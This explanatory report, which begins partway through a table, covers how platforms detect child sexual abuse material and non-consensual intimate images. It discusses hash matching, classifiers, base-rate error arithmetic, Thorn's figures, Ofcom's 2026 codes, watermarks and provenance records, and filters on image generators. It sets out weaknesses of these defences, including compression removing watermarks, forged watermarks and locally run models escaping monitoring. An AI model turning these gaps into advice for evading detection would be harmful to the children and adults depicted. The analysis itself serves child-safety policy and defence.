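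| Encrypted hash matching | An encrypted hash | Whether a listed hash is close | Copies of listed images |

### How a classifier judges a picture

Developers train a classifier on many pictures that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, adjusting it until abusive pictures tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. The classifier then scores each new picture, and the platform flags those above a cut-off it has chosen. The score depends on features that many abusive pictures share, so a classifier can in principle recognise all five kinds of image described earlier, including wholly generated ones.

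Thorn's detection tool, Safer, combines a hash list with classifiers of this kind. In July 2026 Thorn (2026) announced three more, which estimate nudity, sexual content and "apparent maturity level". Each returns a label and a confidence score, so moderators can look at the most serious cases first. Both the software and human reviewers can estimate only how old a person looks, and a wholly generated person has no actual age to check the estimate against.

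Possessing CSAM is a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries, with narrow exceptions, so a company can't simply collect examples to train a detector. Developers have to work with the police or with organisations that are legally allowed to hold the material. Thorn developed its new classifiers with support from INTERPOL's DevOps community.

Testing faces the same legal problem, and it also requires harmless images. A test set of only abuse images would show how many the tool catches but not how often it flags a family's beach photographs. Ofcom's *Annexes 11-14* discuss how independent testing might work and how to keep developers from using the test images beforehand. A classifier may do well on images it was trained on and much worse on others. Synthetic images make testing harder still, because an existing test set contains nothing from generators released after it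 was assembled.

### Thorn's figures and the rarity of abuse images

Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that Safer processed 415.4 billion files in 2025 for customers that now include more than 80 platforms. Safer matched 1,458,545 files to known CSAM, and its classifiers flagged more than 3.84 million as suspected new CSAM.

Thorn's flags are predictions that somebody still has to check, whereas its matches are to images that somebody had already confirmed. Thorn doesn't report how many of the predictions were right, so these numbers don't show that new material outnumbers known material by more than two to one. "New" also means only that the file matched nothing on Thorn's lists. It could be a generated image, a recent photograph or an old one that no organisation had listed, and Thorn gives no breakdown. The figures come from Thorn, which makes the tool, and neither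 of its two announcements includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, for AI-generated images or any others.

Those rates matter because abuse images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose that 10 images in a million are abusive, and that a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would find nine of the ten but also flag about 1,000 harmless images, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The developer could still truthfully advertise the tool as 99.9% accurate, because it would classify all but about 1,000 of the million images correctly.

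The same classifier does far better where abuse is more common:

| Abusive images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

The top row might describe a general photo-sharing service and the bottom one a suspect's hard drive. A tool that works well for the police can therefore overwhelm a large platform's moderators. The platform can raise the cut-off to reduce false flags, but it will then miss more abusive images.

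If Thorn's classifiers had the example's false-alarm rate of 0.1% and checked all 415.4 billion files, they would have produced more than 400 million false flags, over a hundred times the number of flags Thorn reports. Either their real rate was much lower or they checked only a small part of the files. Thorn's totals don't show which, and they are consistent with almost any share of the flags being correct.

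Britain's National Crime Agency wanted official tests to cover real, partly synthetic and wholly synthetic images, and asked who would supply and store the test data, according to Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom decided in May 2026 against mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, and backed accreditation by audit instead. Ofcom's *Annex 10 draft minimum standards of accuracy* had proposed that the audit assess a tool's technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An audit can show whether a developer tested its tool carefully, but a platform can't tell which tool makes fewer mistakes on synthetic material unless competing tools are run on the same images.

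### Why classifiers are weaker for intimate images

A child's consent has no bearing on whether a sexual image is illegal, so a classifier for CSAM mainly has to estimate age and sexual content, both of which are at least partly visible. Whether an intimate image of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which no tool can detect from the picture. The same file can be lawful when the person depicted posts it and abusive when a former partner does.

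A classifier can still detect nudity, and another model may be able to tell that a picture is probably synthetic. Together they can flag generated nudes for a moderator to review, but they can't establish whether the person shown exists or, if so, agreed to the picture. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article by the lawyer Graham Smith, makes the broader point that automated tools process a user's post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while the facts that determine whether an offence took place are often found elsewhere.

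### The British codes of November 2026

Ofcom's May 2026 decision recommends hash matching for intimate images. For CSAM, Ofcom now goes further and recommends that relevant services use "proactive technologies" to detect images that nobody has previously identified (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). On 16 November 2026 the British government laid before Parliament a new code on these technologies and amendments to four of Ofcom's codes of practice, which set out ways for companies to meet their legal duties under the Online Safety Act.

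Parliament has 40 days to object. If it doesn't, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, gives February 2027 as the expected date. The recommendation on unknown CSAM applies to large platforms and only to what users share publicly. Ofcom also considered requiring automatic fraud detection, but dropped the idea because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. It plans to consult on other harms in spring 2027.

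The draft that Ofcom consulted on in 2025 set conditions for accuracy, which Smith's article describes in detail, but no figures. A provider would have to strike an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall (the share of abusive images that the tool finds). It would consider how common the material was on its service, how many detections were false, how well later checks caught the errors, and how important it was not to send false reports to the police. People would review an "appropriate proportion" of the detections, giving priority to those most likely to be wrong.

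Smith objects that two similar services could follow these instructions and reach very different views on how many lawful posts they may wrongly block. Ofcom acknowledged in its consultation that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Precision depends on how common abuse is, so the same classifier's flags may be correct 0.9% of the time on one service and 99% on another. That is a reason not to demand the same precision everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a limit on the share of harmless uploads that a tool may flag, because that share doesn't depend on how common abuse is.

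Privacy campaigners have objected most strongly to scanning private messages. When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the platform can't read them, so software would have to check pictures on the user's device before they are sent. According to TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*, Ofcom said its earlier hash matching proposals did not recommend breaking end-to-end encryption. Robin Wilton of the Internet Society took this to mean that any scanning on encrypted services would have to happen on the device. In November Ofcom said it had no power under the Act to regulate devices, and left such scanning out of the codes.

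Ofcom's guidance lets platforms judge an encrypted group chat as a whole by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that appear in a British police report. Ofcom acknowledges that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". This method would also do little to find a newly generated picture in a group with an innocuous name.

A separate power in the Act allows Ofcom to order a company to use accredited software to search for CSAM, including in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force in September 2026. When the codes were published in November, Ofcom had not announced that any tool had passed.

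In the European Union, voluntary scanning of private messages has relied on a temporary exception to the privacy rules. Lawmakers adopted the exception in 2021 and extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. The IWF has been campaigning for a permanent Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which EU institutions have been negotiating.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Some companies that run image generators mark their models' output. A watermark is a faint signal in the picture itself that software designed to detect it can read. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file, stating which tool made or edited it. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it.

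Both can help a platform or an analyst recognise a new image as synthetic, but they don't show whether it is abusive. A generated landscape may carry the same watermark as a generated abuse image, and a photograph of real abuse carries none. The mark is therefore most useful after a classifier or a person has found the image, when investigators need to know whether it is a photograph of a child who may be in danger.

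A missing mark proves little, because many generators don't add one and ordinary handling can remove it. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* that many watermarks sit in an image's fine detail, which compression damages when people share the image. A C2PA signature stops being valid when the image changes. Editing software could keep the record usable by proving which changes it made, but Singhi and colleagues don't expect many programs to support this.

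If a watermarking model leaks or its maker publishes it, other people may also be able to add the mark to images that the model didn't produce. A photograph of real abuse could then appear synthetic, and investigators who relied on the mark alone might give less priority to finding the child.

Singhi and colleagues propose a registry in which companies that run image generators would store an encrypted perceptual hash of every image as it is made. Someone who later found the image, even resized, could look up its source. The registry would avoid the delay that makes ordinary hash lists useless for new images, because it would hold the hash before the image was posted. But a match would show only which company's model made the image, and the registry would not include images from people who run models on their own computers.

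For images that aren't in the registry, the system falls back on a detector that looks for traces of AI generation. Such detectors often do poorly on images from generators that weren't in their training data, and resizing or compression can destroy the traces. Singhi and colleagues report that, on images from commonly used generators, their detector improves accuracy in telling synthetic images from real ones by 25% over existing methods. This result doesn't measure how well the detector recognises abuse.

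### Stopping images before they exist

Developers can try to stop a model from producing abusive images, so that there are fewer to find. They can remove CSAM from the training data, as Amazon did. They can also refuse prompts that ask for abusive images, and check both the photographs users upload and the images the model returns. Thorn's customers include services with generative AI features, which can use the same hash list and classifiers as a social network.

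Each of these checks has gaps. Cleaning the training data removes images of real victims, but a model may still be able to produce abuse images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures. A prompt filter checks only the words, and the user's intention may be clear only from the accompanying photograph. A check on outputs has the same error rates as any other classifier, but a mistake does less harm because a user who is wrongly refused a picture loses a few seconds, rather than facing a possible police investigation after being wrongly reported for CSAM.

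The largest gap is models that people have downloaded, because companies can't monitor the prompts and outputs or take the models back. The shared lists of abusive models that NIST wants would help hosting sites remove them. But like lists of images, they can't include anything that nobody has found yet, and they may need separate entries for altered versions.

Britain has also decided to make it a criminal offence to make or supply AI tools that create intimate images, as Ofcom noted in its May statement on such images. A ban can be used against the businesses behind "nudify" services before they have a victim. It is harder to enforce against a tool that is already in circulation or whose supplier is abroad.

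### Matching without revealing the hashes

Because a perceptual hash can reveal something about the picture behind it, several research groups have looked for ways to compare hashes without exposing them. Singhi and colleagues describe a system that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers while they are encrypted. The person checking a picture encrypts its hash, and the servers compute the Hamming distance between this hash and each database entry without decrypting either. Several organisations must then cooperate to decrypt the result, so none of them can decrypt the database alone.

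This could reduce the harm from a leak for victims who submit hashes of intimate photographs. It could also let a platform check uploads without giving the list's operator a copy of every hash.

Encryption doesn't change what the hash can recognise, so a new image still has no match and false matches can still occur. Singhi and colleagues calculate their risk of false matches by treating the 96 bits of their hash as independent coin tosses, after processing meant to make the bits less related. NeuralHash is also 96 bits long, and it produced far more false matches on portraits than independent bits would. Secrecy also makes a wrong entry harder for outsiders to notice, so someone with access has to check the list.

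### From the first flag to the next copy

Hash matching and classifiers work best in sequence. A platform first compares each upload with the hash list, which is quick and needs no judgement about content. The classifier then scans the uploads that do not match, and a trained reviewer checks the images it flags. If the reviewer finds CSAM, the platform reports it, and an organisation such as NCMEC can confirm the image and list its hash. Thorn also adds new material to its hash library after someone has verified it.

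In the earlier example, reviewers would look at about 1,009 flagged pictures to find nine abusive ones. If users later posted 50 copies of each, a classifier alone would flag about 405 of the 450 copies, and a person would have to look at each flagged copy. With the nine hashes on its list, the platform can recognise nearly all the copies, if they stay within the match threshold. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the British government department responsible for online safety, says an advantage of hash matching is that a platform can remove a copy without anyone seeing it first.

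The tenth image, which the classifier missed, stays online until a user reports it or an analyst finds it. If the person who made the other nine generates nine more, the classifier and the reviewers have to check those too.

Intimate images of adults usually have to be reported first by the person depicted, because neither a classifier nor a moderator can determine whether that person consented. The platform can then remove the image and add its hash to a list.
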